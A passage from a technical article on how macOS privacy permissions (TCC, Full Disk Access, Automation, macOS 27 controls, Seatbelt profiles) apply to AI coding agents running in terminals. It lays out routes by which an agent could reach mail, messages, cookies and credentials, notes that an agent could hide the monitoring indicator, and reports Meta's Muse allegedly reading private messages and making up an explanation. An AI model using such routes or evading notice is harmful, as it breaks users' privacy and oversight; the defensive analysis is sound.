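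Apple has since added a separate control, which its page *Allow a remote computer to access your Mac* describes as a switch in the Sharing settings called "Allow full disk access for remote users". Tsai's *Allowing a Remote Computer to Access Your Mac* reports that remote file copying failed until he turned this switch on, and that adding `sshd` to Full Disk Access had not helped. The old helper is still in use. Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, found `sshd-keygen-wrapper` among the programs with Full Disk Access on a MacBook Air in October. Neither Apple's page nor Tsai's explains how the switch and the list entry relate.

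An agent that a developer starts over SSH therefore has the same access as remote users, whatever Terminal's settings are. An agent running locally in Terminal could also get this access by connecting to the same Mac with `ssh localhost`, if Remote Login is on and the agent can use a stored SSH key. TCC should then attribute the agent's commands to the SSH helper, so if remote users have full disk access, removing Terminal's Full Disk Access would not be enough to keep the agent out of the mail folder.

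It is harder to tell which app is responsible for an agent running in a terminal multiplexer. Programs such as tmux keep shells running in a background server, so a developer can close the window, leave an agent working and reconnect later from another window or terminal app. By then the app that started the server may have quit.

*Tmux Ls Operation Not Permitted* (2022) describes an `ls` command that failed in a new tmux session on macOS 13. The writer added tmux to the Full Disk Access list, quit all tmux sessions and started a new one, and `ls` worked. Either the new permission or the restart could explain this. TCC may attribute the shells' access to tmux, or the new tmux server may have started with a working link to the terminal app after quitting every session ended the old server. The writer made both changes at once and did not check the log.

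Apple's statements don't settle it either. Quinn asked the developer in *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure* whether the helper process was supposed to keep running after its app had quit. This suggests that the answer can affect attribution, but the thread ends there. The Eclectic Light Company writes that every process ultimately has a graphical app responsible for it, but Oakley's SSH trace on the same site contradicts this. Until someone publishes a proper test, a developer can run Vestbø's `launchctl procinfo` command on an agent inside tmux, once with the original terminal open and once after quitting it.

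### Keeping an identity from one update to the next

When an agent has its own identity, the user can decide its permissions separately. When drewolbrich refused the agent access to the Desktop folder, Xcode's ordinary assistant kept working. In a terminal, the same refusal would also have blocked the developer's own commands. An agent with its own app can also explain a refusal better than a shell can. When an OpenClaw tool lacks a permission, OpenClaw stops the command, names the missing permission and waits for the user to confirm before the agent tries again.

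The decision lasts only as long as macOS recognises the program. An Apple support engineer explains in *Why does my app lose Screen Recording permission after updating (adhoc signature)?* that macOS generally tracks a program by its designated requirement, a rule in the code signature that later versions can also satisfy. An ad hoc signature, which a developer can make without a certificate, has no such stable rule, so macOS can't match a new version to the old one and the user has to grant the permission again.

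OpenClaw gives its developers and users four conditions for keeping permissions:

- The app stays at the same path, such as `/Applications/OpenClaw.app`.
- The bundle identifier stays the same. Development builds use a different one, so they need their own permissions.
- The app has a real signature, because macOS does not keep permissions for unsigned or ad hoc signed builds.
- The signature comes from the same kind of developer certificate each time.

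The condition about the path may be stricter than necessary for a packaged app, but it matters for a bare executable, which TCC identifies by its path. The Claude agent's path in Xcode contained the version number 26.3, so if a later version has its own folder, TCC will treat it as a new client and prompt again, whether the user had allowed or refused access before.

The user may not be able to tell when macOS fails to recognize an app. OpenClaw describes Accessibility entries that stay switched on in System Settings even though the stored code requirement belongs to an older build. To fix this, the user has to remove the entry, add the app again and restart it.

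Prompts can also become routine. In *Permissions issue with Noteplan3 folder*, a user of the note-taking app NotePlan reports that after an update to the Claude app, macOS asked on every run whether "claude" could access data from other apps. The prompt named the agent, which a terminal's prompt would not have done, but a user who sees it several times a day learns little from it. macOS 27 normally refuses this kind of access without showing anything.

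The usual fix for such trouble is to grant a larger permission. In *Cursor regularly loses Documents access on Mac*, a user reports that Cursor loses access to the Documents folder every few days, and Cursor's staff suggest turning on Full Disk Access as a temporary workaround. That would replace access to one folder with access to nearly all protected files. A separate identity for an agent is therefore most useful when its maker ships it as a signed app with a fixed bundle identifier. A bare executable whose path or signature changes with each update can end up with as much access as the terminal had.

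## What Full Disk Access in the terminal opens to an agent

How much an agent gains from a terminal's permissions depends mostly on whether the terminal has Full Disk Access. Apple warns that an app with this permission can read, change, delete and export all files on the Mac without asking. There is no read-only version, so an agent that can search the user's mail can also delete it by mistake.

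If the terminal has neither Full Disk Access nor a Files and Folders grant, a program that tries to read the Documents folder triggers a prompt, but one that tries to open a folder that requires Full Disk Access gets an error without a prompt (Fileside, 2024).

| Data | Terminal with no grant | Terminal with the Documents grant | Terminal with Full Disk Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in `~/code`, SSH keys, cloud credentials | Open | Open | Open |
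| Documents | Prompt | Open | Open |
| Desktop, Downloads | Prompt | Prompt | Open |
| Apple's Mail and Messages, Safari data, Time Machine backups | Error | Error | Open |
| Chrome and Firefox profiles in macOS 27 | Error | Error | Probably open |
| Private files of another account | Error | Error | Open only to commands run as root |

### TCC checks the broad permission first

A log study that Oakley published on the Eclectic Light Company blog in April 2026 shows how the two kinds of permission interact. He used his own test app, Insent, on macOS 26.4. One of its buttons lists the Documents folder, picks a text file at random and displays the beginning of it.

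When Oakley clicked the button, sandboxd intercepted the attempt to list the folder and sent TCC two queries. The first was about Full Disk Access and went to the system-wide tccd. About 30 milliseconds later, the second went to the user's own tccd and was only about the Documents folder. Between the two queries, TCC identified the attribution chain so that it would check the right app.

If the terminal app has Full Disk Access, macOS lets the agent list the Documents folder. Otherwise, macOS applies the stored decision about Documents, or prompts the user if there isn't one.

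In System Settings, switching off Documents access for an app denies it that folder without a prompt, but switching off Full Disk Access denies nothing by itself, because TCC then applies the narrower permissions. Oakley demonstrated this by allowing Insent to read Documents, switching that access off and then adding Insent to the Full Disk Access list. Insent could read the folder again. When he removed it from the list, the earlier refusal took effect again.

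While Terminal has Full Disk Access, an agent running in it can read Documents even if the developer earlier refused Terminal access to that folder. If the developer had instead clicked Allow for Documents, the agent can still read the folder after Terminal loses Full Disk Access. To make macOS show the prompt again, the developer has to remove Terminal's entry under Files & Folders, and may also have to log out or restart.

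### The data an agent can reach

For years, developers had to work out the scope of Full Disk Access for themselves. *Terminal and Full Disk Access* quotes the maker of an app that measures folder sizes, who could not tell whether a missing permission or something else had made a total too small. An agent that counts or searches files has the same problem.

Apple's November 2026 support page is more specific, listing messages, emails, photos and videos, and data from other user accounts, followed by "and more". Tenable's *2.6.2.1 Audit Full Disk Access for Applications*, a security checklist item, adds Safari data and system logs.

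**Messages.** The Messages app keeps its history in a SQLite database in the user's Library folder. Apple encrypts iMessages in transit between devices, but a program that can open this database can read the text with `sqlite3`, a tool that comes with macOS. The history may include login codes that banks and other services send by text message. Before the macOS 27.3 beta, no permission narrower than Full Disk Access covered this database, so an agent needed access to nearly everything else to search someone's messages there. In the dispute over Meta's Muse agent, a journalist accused it of reading private messages.

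**Mail.** Access to email can also give access to other accounts, since many websites send password-reset links by email. Before users approve access, the macOS 27.3 beta tells them how many emails an app could reach, according to AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026). The special protection applies to Apple's Mail app, not to email in general. In a comment on *Terminal and Full Disk Access*, Beatrix Willius asks why other email programs don't get the same treatment. Thunderbird, for example, keeps its mail in a Library folder that isn't on the published lists of protected places.

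**Browsing history and website sessions.** In macOS 27.3, users who turn on Full Disk Access must confirm that the app will be able to "Browse As You on Websites". The app can do this because websites store a cookie in the browser to identify a logged-in session, and a program with a copy of that cookie can often use the account without the password. OpenClaw's agent can sync browser cookies, but its Mac app asks for confirmation before turning syncing on, with Cancel as the default button, and again before adding a website. An agent in a terminal with Full Disk Access could copy Safari's cookie file with `cp` without triggering such a dialog.

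Users must confirm that the app can view hidden and recently deleted photos. The Photos app normally requires a password or fingerprint to show these albums, but that lock does not stop a program from reading the picture files directly.

**Backups.** In The Eclectic Light Company's tests, Insent could not read Time Machine backups by asking for consent. An agent with Full Disk Access can search any backup connected to the Mac. Deleting a sensitive file before installing an agent may not help, because a backup could still contain an older copy.

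### Why terminals have it

Apple's Terminal doesn't have Full Disk Access until someone turns it on, often because a script failed with "Operation not permitted". Johnson, quoted in *Terminal and Full Disk Access*, says many expert users turn it on because the permission prompts in Terminal quickly become "very annoying". One commenter there always gives Terminal Full Disk Access and wants every program in it to have the same access.

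Less experienced users sometimes turn on Full Disk Access to repair a fault in TCC. It stays on until someone turns it off, whereas `sudo` raises a command's privileges only while that command runs. Tsai suspects that people often forget to turn it off after a repair.

Trust in the terminal's maker is another reason. In October 2026, Moren found three ordinary apps with Full Disk Access on a MacBook Air: Terminal, the text editor BBEdit and the backup program SuperDuper. Moren trusts all three because they have a long history and need the access to do their job. Tenable similarly recommends granting the permission only to apps that come from verified developers and have a legitimate operational need. Terminal could easily meet both conditions, but they do not cover the programs that run inside it.

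Agent makers also encourage users to grant more access. When file reads hang in Desktop, Documents or Downloads, OpenClaw tells users to grant folder access to the process doing the reading, such as Terminal, iTerm or the SSH process. These instructions don't require Full Disk Access, but Cursor's staff suggested it as a temporary fix for lost access to Documents.

Full Disk Access brings little benefit for ordinary coding work. Without it, even a project in Documents needs only one click on Allow. The system logs and other apps' data are sometimes useful for debugging, but few projects need the user's mail. A terminal used for programming also falls outside the permission's stated purpose. According to Tsai, System Settings in the macOS 27.3 beta describes Full Disk Access as intended only for apps that copy or scan all of a user's data, such as backup and security software.

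### What Full Disk Access does not override

Full Disk Access does not override Unix permissions or access control lists, which limits the access to other accounts that Apple warns about. An agent runs under the developer's account, and Unix permissions normally keep that account out of another user's Documents folder and mail.

Root privileges remove this obstacle. If the developer types a password for a `sudo` command, or has set up `sudo` to work without one, the agent can use root privileges together with Full Disk Access to read the other account's mail.

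Encryption protects a file from an agent only if the file is still locked when the agent opens it. FileVault encrypts the Mac's whole disk, which protects a stolen laptop, but once the user has logged in, macOS decrypts files for any program allowed to read them, including an agent. A password manager encrypts its vault separately, so an agent can copy the vault file but can't read the passwords without the key. The same is true of an encrypted disk image that the user hasn't opened. A copy still carries some risk, since whoever obtains it can keep trying to guess a weak password.

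### Browser and wallet data in macOS 27

Many Mac apps, including most browsers, don't run in Apple's App Sandbox and keep their data in `~/Library/Application Support`. For a long time, TCC did not protect these folders, so an agent could read a Firefox profile even if its terminal had no permissions. macOS 27 began protecting the folders of selected apps, including Firefox.

In August 2026 Apple added a list of these apps to XProtect, the malware protection built into macOS. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) found eight apps in the first version:

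- the chat app Discord
- the browsers Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox
- the cryptocurrency wallets Ledger Live, Exodus and Wasabi

The list gives each app's protected folder and the code signatures of the programs that may open it. Firefox can therefore read its own profile, but `cat`'s own signature does not give it access. Because the list is part of XProtect, Apple can add apps without releasing a new version of macOS.

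Half a dozen subfolders are exempt. Some belong to web apps that users install through Chrome. Others hold files that list the outside programs a browser's extensions may communicate with. A password manager, for example, may need to add such a file to connect to its browser extension. An agent can presumably still write to these subfolders.

Users can make exceptions for particular apps. BrowserFairy, an app that opens links in the right browser profile, directs its users to Files & Folders, where macOS 27 shows a separate switch for each browser. If a terminal gets such a switch and the user turns it on, every agent in that terminal should be able to read that browser's profile.

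It is less clear whether Full Disk Access also opens these folders. Reguła's discovery of the protection doesn't answer this, because the Terminal used didn't have Full Disk Access. BrowserFairy says its users don't need Full Disk Access for the fix, but doesn't say whether granting it would work. A commenter on *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* asks how to work in a Firefox profile from a terminal now, since some of the files there are meant for people to edit.

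Full Disk Access probably opens them. Apple describes it as access to all files on the Mac and lists no exception for these apps. In Oakley's study of macOS 26.4, it also overrode a refusal of access to a single folder. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, but a developer can do one in a minute by listing the Firefox profile folder from a terminal with Full Disk Access. Without that test, it is safer to assume that an agent in such a terminal can read the profile.

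### The permissions database before and after macOS 27

Before macOS 27, Full Disk Access could also give an agent permissions unrelated to files. A command could edit the user's own TCC database and add a row that allowed Terminal to use the camera. TCC would then treat that row as the user's decision.

An agent could not have used this method to give Terminal Full Disk Access in the first place. TCC stores that permission in the system-wide database, which System Integrity Protection protects from changes, even by root.

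In macOS 27, Apple closed this route by moving the user's database. According to the release notes, quoted by Tsai (2026), apps can no longer access the local TCC database directly. But this also stops developers from reading the rows to check permissions when System Settings leaves out an entry.

### Access that System Settings does not show

An agent may be able to read a protected folder even if its terminal lacks Full Disk Access and System Settings shows access to that folder as off. The cause is the `com.apple.macl` attribute, which macOS adds to a file or folder when a user chooses it for an app.

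Oakley tested this with another Insent button that lets the user choose a folder in an Open dialog. After he chose a protected folder, Insent could list its contents and read a file that he had not picked individually. The Eclectic Light Company explains that the kernel's sandbox code checks the attribute without involving TCC. Access that the attribute allows therefore overrides a refusal in System Settings, and Oakley found no informative log entries about it.

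If a developer drags a project folder from Documents into Terminal to avoid typing its path, the attribute probably gives Terminal access to the whole folder. An agent later started from Terminal should have the same access. Turning off Terminal's Documents permission would not revoke it.

Restarting the Mac might stop old marks from working, though Oakley is not sure. The attribute itself survives a restart, but he cites the security researcher Adam Chester, who found that restarting invalidates the tokens the sandbox uses. In Oakley's tests, choosing a folder also did not override the protection of iCloud Drive or other cloud storage.

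The developer can run `ls -l@` to see whether a folder has the attribute, but the output doesn't show which apps the attribute lets in. Apple probably documents so little about these attributes because an app that could write a working one could bypass TCC.

In *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, a May 2026 thread on Apple's user forum, TomCruiseMissile suspects that the same attribute locked Terminal and iTerm2 out of a project folder in Documents that Claude Code had edited. Both apps had Full Disk Access and a separate grant for Documents, but `ls` failed in both with "Operation not permitted". The folder had a `com.apple.macl` attribute. Identical files in a folder outside Documents opened normally. The trouble began after Claude Code automatically updated from version 2.1.128 to 2.1.132, and the user could find no accompanying macOS update.

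TomCruiseMissile theorized that macOS treated the attribute as an exclusive list and shut out every app not on it. The theory contradicts Oakley's tests, in which the attribute gave an app more access, but it isn't absurd, because macOS also uses the attribute to keep other apps out of sandboxed apps' private folders. Another participant thought a bug in Claude Code or macOS was more likely and pointed out that apps with Full Disk Access sometimes behave as if they didn't have it. Nobody in the thread reproduced the failure or posted a TCC log. This single unconfirmed case is no reason to expect that a folder in Documents is safe from an agent whose terminal has Full Disk Access.

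### Sensitive files that TCC does not protect

Many of a developer's most valuable files are open to an agent in any terminal, with or without Full Disk Access:

- SSH keys in `~/.ssh`, which can log in to servers and code-hosting services
- cloud credentials in folders such as `~/.aws`
- `.env` files in project folders, which often contain database passwords and API keys
- the shell's history file, which records typed commands and sometimes the passwords in them
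- source code in most folders outside Desktop, Documents and Downloads

None of these places is on The Eclectic Light Company's list of protected folders. OpenClaw relies on this when it suggests moving files to `~/.openclaw/workspace` to avoid folder permissions. TomCruiseMissile likewise regained access immediately by moving the project out of Documents.

External drives can have the same gap in protection. macOS normally asks for permission before a program reads from or writes to a removable volume. But The Eclectic Light Company found no protection on a second volume of a backup drive that macOS had mounted during startup. An SSD connected well after login was protected. An archive on a drive that is always plugged in may therefore be open to every agent on the Mac.

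A passphrase on an SSH key is only a partial defence. It encrypts the key file, so an agent that copies the file can't use it without the passphrase. But many developers unlock the key once and leave it in `ssh-agent`, a background program that uses the key for the user's other programs. A coding agent can then log in to a server without reading the key. Similarly, if the developer has logged in to a cloud service's command-line tool, the commands that the agent runs with it use the developer's session.

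In *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, etresoft advises developers never to let tools such as git or Docker touch Desktop, Documents or Downloads. Keeping projects outside these protected folders spares developers prompts and odd failures, and the terminal no longer needs a Documents grant that would also give it access to tax returns and letters. But any other unsandboxed program on the Mac can then read the project without a prompt.

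For a developer with access to a company's servers, unprotected files such as cloud credentials may matter more than the protected ones. An agent that reads private messages harms the developer and the people in those conversations, while a stolen cloud credential can expose every customer's data. Removing Full Disk Access from the terminal is still worthwhile, because it blocks access to mail, messages and backups with little disruption to everyday work. It does not protect the credentials, which need another barrier, such as a Seatbelt profile that blocks reading them.

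## Camera, microphone, screen and control of other apps

Full Disk Access covers stored files. TCC requires separate permissions to turn on the camera, capture the screen or send a message from the Mail app. An agent in a terminal depends on the terminal's permissions for these actions too, but a single decision to allow or deny one can cover much more or much less than a decision about a folder.

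| Permission | What one decision covers | What an agent gains if its terminal has it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | One app | Photos and video from the camera |
| Microphone | One app | Sound from the room |
| Automation | One app's control of one other app | Whatever the other app's scripting commands can return or do |
| Screen recording | One app's view of all windows | Pictures of anything on display |
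| Accessibility, before macOS 27 | One app's control of all other apps | The text in their windows, plus clicks and keystrokes |

### Recording sound, pictures and the screen

The camera and microphone permissions are each either on or off for an app. If a developer gives Terminal the microphone permission so they can dictate instructions to an agent, any test script that later runs in Terminal can also record the room.

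A green light comes on beside the Mac's built-in camera while a program uses it, and an orange dot appears in the menu bar while a program uses the microphone. No similar indicator appears when an agent reads a file.

The screen-recording permission covers every window. An agent in a terminal that has this permission can run `screencapture`, a macOS command that saves a picture of the screen, to check the layout of an app it is building. The same command also captures an email or bank statement that is open on the screen. TCC protects the mail folder, but that protection doesn't extend to a message displayed on the screen.

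Apple prefers apps to use a system picker, in which the user selects the window to share. macOS 15 introduced a monthly prompt for apps that record the screen without the picker. Pixel Envy's *MacOS Sequoia Shipped With the Annoying Screen Recording Permissions Dialog* criticizes the prompt's wording, "requesting to bypass the system window picker", as too technical for most users. It also quotes Andrew Cunningham of Ars Technica, who finds the prompt justified for apps that could collect so much data. If a coding agent takes screenshots through a terminal, the prompt will probably name the terminal app, and it may appear weeks after the agent's last screenshot.

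### Reading and operating windows

The Accessibility permission lets screen readers and voice control tools read the text in other apps' windows and press their buttons. It is harder to grant than most permissions. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* describes an alert with no Allow button. The user can click Deny or open System Settings and turn the permission on there. Apple warns that an app with this permission also gets access to contacts, calendars and other information.

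If a terminal has the Accessibility permission, an agent running in it can select a message in Mail's window and read the text, even without Full Disk Access. It can also click Send. A developer at the desk would probably see the windows change, but many people leave agents unattended.

In macOS 27, organizations can set default permissions for each app on their Macs, including Accessibility, camera, microphone and local network access. The user sees one prompt with the organization's name and its reason, and clicking Allow approves these permissions together, with no further prompts. If a company did this for a terminal app, one click would give every agent running in it all of those permissions.

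### A script that asks Mail for data

Automation is the permission an agent is most likely to need for everyday requests. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find a bug report that a customer sent by email. Terminal doesn't have Full Disk Access, so the agent can't search the mail folder. Instead it runs a one-line script:

`osascript -e 'tell application "Mail" to get subject of messages of inbox'`

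The `osascript` tool runs scripts in AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling apps. Under the usual attribution rule, the request proceeds as follows:

1. `osascript` sends Mail an Apple event containing the command.
2. TCC follows the attribution chain from `osascript` through the agent to Terminal. It then looks for a decision about Terminal's control of Mail and finds none.
3. macOS shows a prompt that Terminal wants to control Mail. The prompt mentions neither the agent nor `osascript`.
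4. The developer clicks Allow, and TCC stores the decision.
5. Mail looks up the subjects in its own message store and returns them to `osascript`, which prints them. The agent process can then send them to the language model.

The stored row for Terminal's control of Mail has `kTCCServiceAppleEvents` as the service and `com.apple.Terminal` as the client. An additional field, `indirect_object_identifier`, holds the controlled app's identifier, `com.apple.mail`, so each Automation decision applies to a pair of apps.

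The next day, another agent in Terminal requests the full text of a message from Mail. TCC finds the same row and allows the request without a prompt. It would do the same if an installation script used Mail to delete or send messages, because the permission has no read-only version and the row doesn't record which commands the developer meant to allow.

A script that reads tomorrow's appointments from Calendar triggers a new prompt because it involves a different pair of apps. Running the original Mail script in iTerm2 triggers one for the same reason. If the developer clicks Don't Allow, `osascript` reports that it is not authorized to send Apple events to Mail. An agent can interpret that error more easily than "Operation not permitted".

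Users can change these decisions in the Automation list in Privacy & Security, as described in Apple's *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac*. The command `tccutil reset AppleEvents com.apple.Terminal` erases all of Terminal's pairs, and macOS then prompts again for each.

Developers of command-line tools can keep permission prompts from appearing in the terminal's name. Peter Steinberger, a developer quoted by Tsai, recommends embedding a property file in the tool, signing it with the right entitlements and, optionally, disclaiming it. Otherwise, he says, the dialog attributes the request to the hosting app. Few scripts that an agent writes during a task will have any of this setup.

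### Getting data through another app

In the Mail example, TCC checks whether Terminal may control Mail. Mail, not Terminal, then opens the mail folder, using its access to its own messages, and returns the data in its reply. An app that is allowed to control another app can therefore get data that it could not read itself.

How much an agent can get by controlling another app depends on that app. An app with few scripting commands may expose only the names of its open windows. One that can open any file and return its contents gives the agent about the same file access as the app itself. If the app has Full Disk Access, an agent allowed to control it may be able to reach mail, messages and backups, even though the terminal isn't on the Full Disk Access list.

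Refusing an app one permission may leave it another route to the same data. TCC has a service for calendar data, which Oakley triggered with `ls`, and a separate permission for controlling the Calendar app. A developer who has refused Terminal access to calendar data can still allow it to control Calendar, and a script can then get the same appointments through the app.

The prompt names the app that the script is trying to control, which gives the user some warning. Apple's *Mac User Guide* gives the harmless example of an app that uses Reminders to set a reminder about a calendar event. It also says that any information the controlling app collects falls under that app's own privacy policy. When an agent runs in a terminal, users can learn little from the terminal's policy about where their data goes, since the agent may send it to a model provider.

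### Reece's two tests

Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., reported that Meta's Muse agent read his private messages without permission, which Meta denied. The dispute led to a small test of both the direct and the indirect route. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes two experiments with Micro.blog for Mac, a blogging app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's App Sandbox.

Reece first added code to Micro.blog that tried to read the Messages database. macOS blocked it, as it does for any app without Full Disk Access. Reece then considered whether Muse could have used a script to make another app with Full Disk Access, such as Terminal, read the database. A prototype in Micro.blog triggered a prompt for permission to control Terminal, and Reece thinks Aten would have noticed that prompt.

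The first result agrees with Apple's documentation, so it probably holds on other Macs too. Reece also writes that no amount of mischief from Meta could override the block, but two tests on one machine can't establish that. They show that macOS stopped one direct attempt and one indirect attempt. There are other indirect routes, such as Johnson's method of opening a shell script in Terminal, which needs no Apple event and which Reece didn't test.

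In the second test, the prompt appeared because TCC had no saved decision for Terminal and Micro.blog. If Reece had clicked Allow for that pair a month earlier, the same script should have run without a prompt. So the tests make Aten's account less likely, but they can't show which permissions were set on Aten's Mac. Reece acknowledges that it is hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. Muse's account doesn't settle it, because Reece says Muse made up its first explanation, that it had read Aten's notifications.

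A coding agent running inside a Terminal with Full Disk Access doesn't face the barrier in the second test, because it doesn't need to control Terminal from outside. The prompt matters more for agents in other apps. If a developer lets a code editor control Terminal, the editor's agent can run commands there with all of Terminal's permissions.

### The new settings in macOS 27

Apple changed the broadest of these permissions twice in 2026. The first change came late in the testing of macOS 27. In *New popups to manage macos 27 beta 5 device control*, a thread on a forum for people who manage company Macs, dmccluskey (2026) reported unexpected new prompts in August for a setting called "Device Control and Data Access". After the public release in September, another participant suspected that this setting had replaced Accessibility, so administrators would have to redo their existing configurations.

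*macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes 9to5Mac's summary of the setting in macOS 27.2. According to Apple's description in that summary, an app with this access could send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any app. Because the setting was a single switch, a user who wanted an agent to click through one app under development had to approve all of that.

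The second beta of macOS 27.3, which Apple released on November 16, splits the Accessibility setting in two. Accessibility is now meant for assistive technologies such as screen readers, whose makers can request an entitlement from Apple. System and App Protection Override is for other software that controls apps or automates tasks.

The user can limit the Override permission to chosen apps. In 9to5Mac's example, an automation tool gets access to Mail but not to Messages. Apple describes a menu next to each chosen app with two options:

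- **Ask First** means that the controlling app needs the user's permission before it controls that app.
- **At Any Time** lets it go ahead without asking.

This could improve control over terminals. A developer could allow Terminal to control only the iOS Simulator, which runs iPhone apps on a Mac, and an agent could then test an app there without gaining control of Messages. The choice would still apply to everything running in Terminal. Ask First also suits only agents whose user is nearby. Steinberger complained that under the new rules, even a Mac with no data to protect could not build iOS apps unattended.

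The user can instead let an app bypass the protections altogether by confirming five warnings and entering a password. Three of the warnings are the same as for Full Disk Access. The other two say that the app can control the Mac, its apps and its settings, and monitor everything the user does. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) found, however, that the permission doesn't seem to include Full Disk Access. Apple may repeat the Full Disk Access warnings because an app that can operate every other app can still use those apps to get much of the same data.

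Sources disagree on whether the new permission covers Automation. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, treats control through Automation as part of it. Tsai thinks "control" here has the Accessibility sense, and notes that System Settings still has a separate Automation list that uses the same word. Apple's description supports Tsai's reading because it mentions seeing every window and capturing every keystroke, neither of which an app can do with Apple events alone. The script that gets subjects from Mail therefore probably still depends on Terminal's Automation permission for Mail. A developer who limits Terminal to a few apps under the new setting should also check the Automation list.

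As with Full Disk Access, existing permissions stay in effect, so a terminal that already had broad control keeps it. Apple says that to narrow that control, the user has to remove the app from the list, add it again and choose specific apps if macOS offers the option.

### The menu bar indicator

macOS 27.3 also shows a blue indicator in the menu bar while one app controls another through the Override permission. It could alert a developer to an agent that starts operating Mail during a coding task. If macOS follows its usual attribution rule, however, the indicator will identify the terminal rather than the agent.

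*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that several early testers complained that the indicator appears whenever an app uses system-level control and that they could not dismiss it. One wanted to hide it for apps that already had permission, such as window managers. John Gruber, whom Tsai quotes, objects that an always-on indicator makes unusual activity harder to notice. His objection would apply to any developer who keeps a window manager running all day.

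Users soon found a Terminal command that hid the indicator. TecStudio's *macOS 27.3 beta 3* (2026) reports that this command stopped working in the third beta and left a smaller white icon. It also reports that another Terminal setting hides that icon. An agent that can run shell commands could presumably change the same setting. The indicator can help catch mistakes, but developers shouldn't rely on it to reveal an agent trying to avoid notice.

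### Devices on the local network

Local network access appears beside these permissions in System Settings, but it doesn't use TCC, so `tccutil` can't reset it, according to Tsai's *Local Network Privacy on Sequoia* (2024). Apps need the permission to connect to nearby devices, including the router, but not to the wider internet, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Manage privacy protection for network devices and others* (2025). Apple's technical note TN3179 exempts tools run from Terminal or over SSH, along with their child processes. Under that rule, an agent in Terminal can connect to a printer or an office file server without a prompt, though developers' reports conflict on whether a prompt appears.

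## How a Seatbelt profile and TCC combine

A Seatbelt profile can stop an agent's command from reading a file even when the terminal has permission to read it. Claude Code, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI can run shell commands under such a profile. But by default their profiles mostly limit writing and allow reading, so whether an agent can read the user's messages still depends on the terminal's permissions.

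### Three conditions for reading a file

A program can read a file only if Unix permissions, the Seatbelt profile (if there is one) and TCC all allow it. TCC allows the read if the file is outside its protection or if the responsible process has a grant that covers it:

`allowed = unix AND profile AND (unprotected OR granted)`

A Seatbelt profile can block an agent from reading a folder even if its terminal has Full Disk Access, but it can't give the agent access that the terminal lacks. For example, a profile that allows reading the whole disk doesn't let the agent read the Messages database if the terminal lacks Full Disk Access. When a user drags a file into the terminal, macOS adds the `com.apple.macl` attribute to the file, which can substitute for a TCC grant for that file.

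A profile applies to one process and the processes it starts, so it can separate an agent's commands from the developer's, which TCC cannot do. When the developer and an agent run the same `cat` command in Terminal, only the agent's `cat` runs under the profile.

### How Apple's own policy brings in TCC

A command under an agent's profile is also subject to Apple's general sandbox policy, the platform sandbox policy. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* explains that this policy enforces part of System Integrity Protection and backs up TCC.

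Most sandbox rules simply allow or deny an operation. Apple's policy also contains rules that allow an operation `with user-approval`, followed by the name of the kind of approval. When an agent's `cat` opens a tax document in the Documents folder, such a rule works roughly like this:

1. The kernel's sandbox extension looks up the file's storage class. Each file belongs to exactly one class at a time, and the extension remembers the result so that it doesn't have to work it out again for every request.
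2. The extension compares the file's path and class, and attributes of the process such as its code signature, with the rules. It finds that this read needs the user's approval.
3. The extension asks sandboxd, which gets tccd's decision about Terminal.

The log traces that The Eclectic Light Company published in April 2026 show how tccd distinguishes the process that sends a request from the app that the request is for. They list sandboxd as the "requesting" process and the test app as the "accessing" one.

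Apple's policy exempts some programs from particular rules, including certain Apple programs that use the camera. These exemptions depend on signatures and entitlements, so an agent can't get one by renaming a program.

### Which check comes first

No published source establishes whether a Seatbelt profile denies a request before TCC prompts the user. *TCC and the macOS Platform Sandbox Policy* explains how Apple's policy reaches TCC, but not what happens when the process also has its own profile. Oakley's traces don't show the order either, because the test app wasn't running under an agent's profile.

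The read fails whichever check runs first, but the side effects differ. If macOS checked TCC first, it could show a prompt for Terminal to access the Documents folder. If the developer clicked Allow, the profile would still block the read, but Terminal would keep the grant.

The profile probably comes first. The kernel extension can apply a plain denial immediately, whereas a TCC check requires two other processes and perhaps an answer from the user. Developers can test this with `sandbox-exec`, the macOS command that starts a program under a given profile. In a Terminal with no Full Disk Access and no decision about Documents, they can run this command with their own user name in place of `me`:

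`sandbox-exec -p '(version 1)(allow default)(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/me/Documents"))' ls /Users/me/Documents`

An error without a prompt would mean that the profile's denial came first.

### What the agents' profiles allow by default

The table shows the defaults for shell commands on a Mac. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, these defaults apply only after the user turns the sandbox on.

| Agent | Sandbox on by default | Reading | Writing | Network |
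|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Almost the whole disk | Working folder, added folders and a temporary folder | New domains need approval |
| Codex CLI | Yes | The whole disk | Workspace and temporary folders | Off |
| Gemini CLI | No | Most of the disk | Project folder | Open |
| Cursor | Yes | The whole disk | Workspace and temporary folders | Blocked except for listed domains |

**Claude Code.** Anthropic states that the default still lets sandboxed commands read credential files, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. Writing is much more restricted. Even inside the project, a sandboxed command can't change shell startup files, git hooks or Claude Code's own settings, because other programs may later run code from those files without a Seatbelt profile. If a command could edit the developer's `.zshrc`, the code it added would run with all of Terminal's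 permissions the next time the developer opened a Terminal tab.

**Codex CLI.** Codex's sandbox appears to allow reading outside the workspace, although OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says it limits what Codex can touch, typically to the current workspace. An April 2026 change note in OpenAI's *codex-core*, part of the agent's source code, calls the read-only and workspace-write modes "full-read sandbox modes". OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents a newer system still in beta, also suggests that the workspace profile allows these reads. Its example of a profile limited to the workspace starts from the built-in workspace profile and has to add a rule against reading the rest of the disk.

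The overview in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* also says that sandboxing limits file access to the project directory. But the default Seatbelt profile, `permissive-open`, limits writes to that directory but allows broad reads and network access. Of Google's six profiles, only the two whose names begin with `strict` are described as restricting reads.

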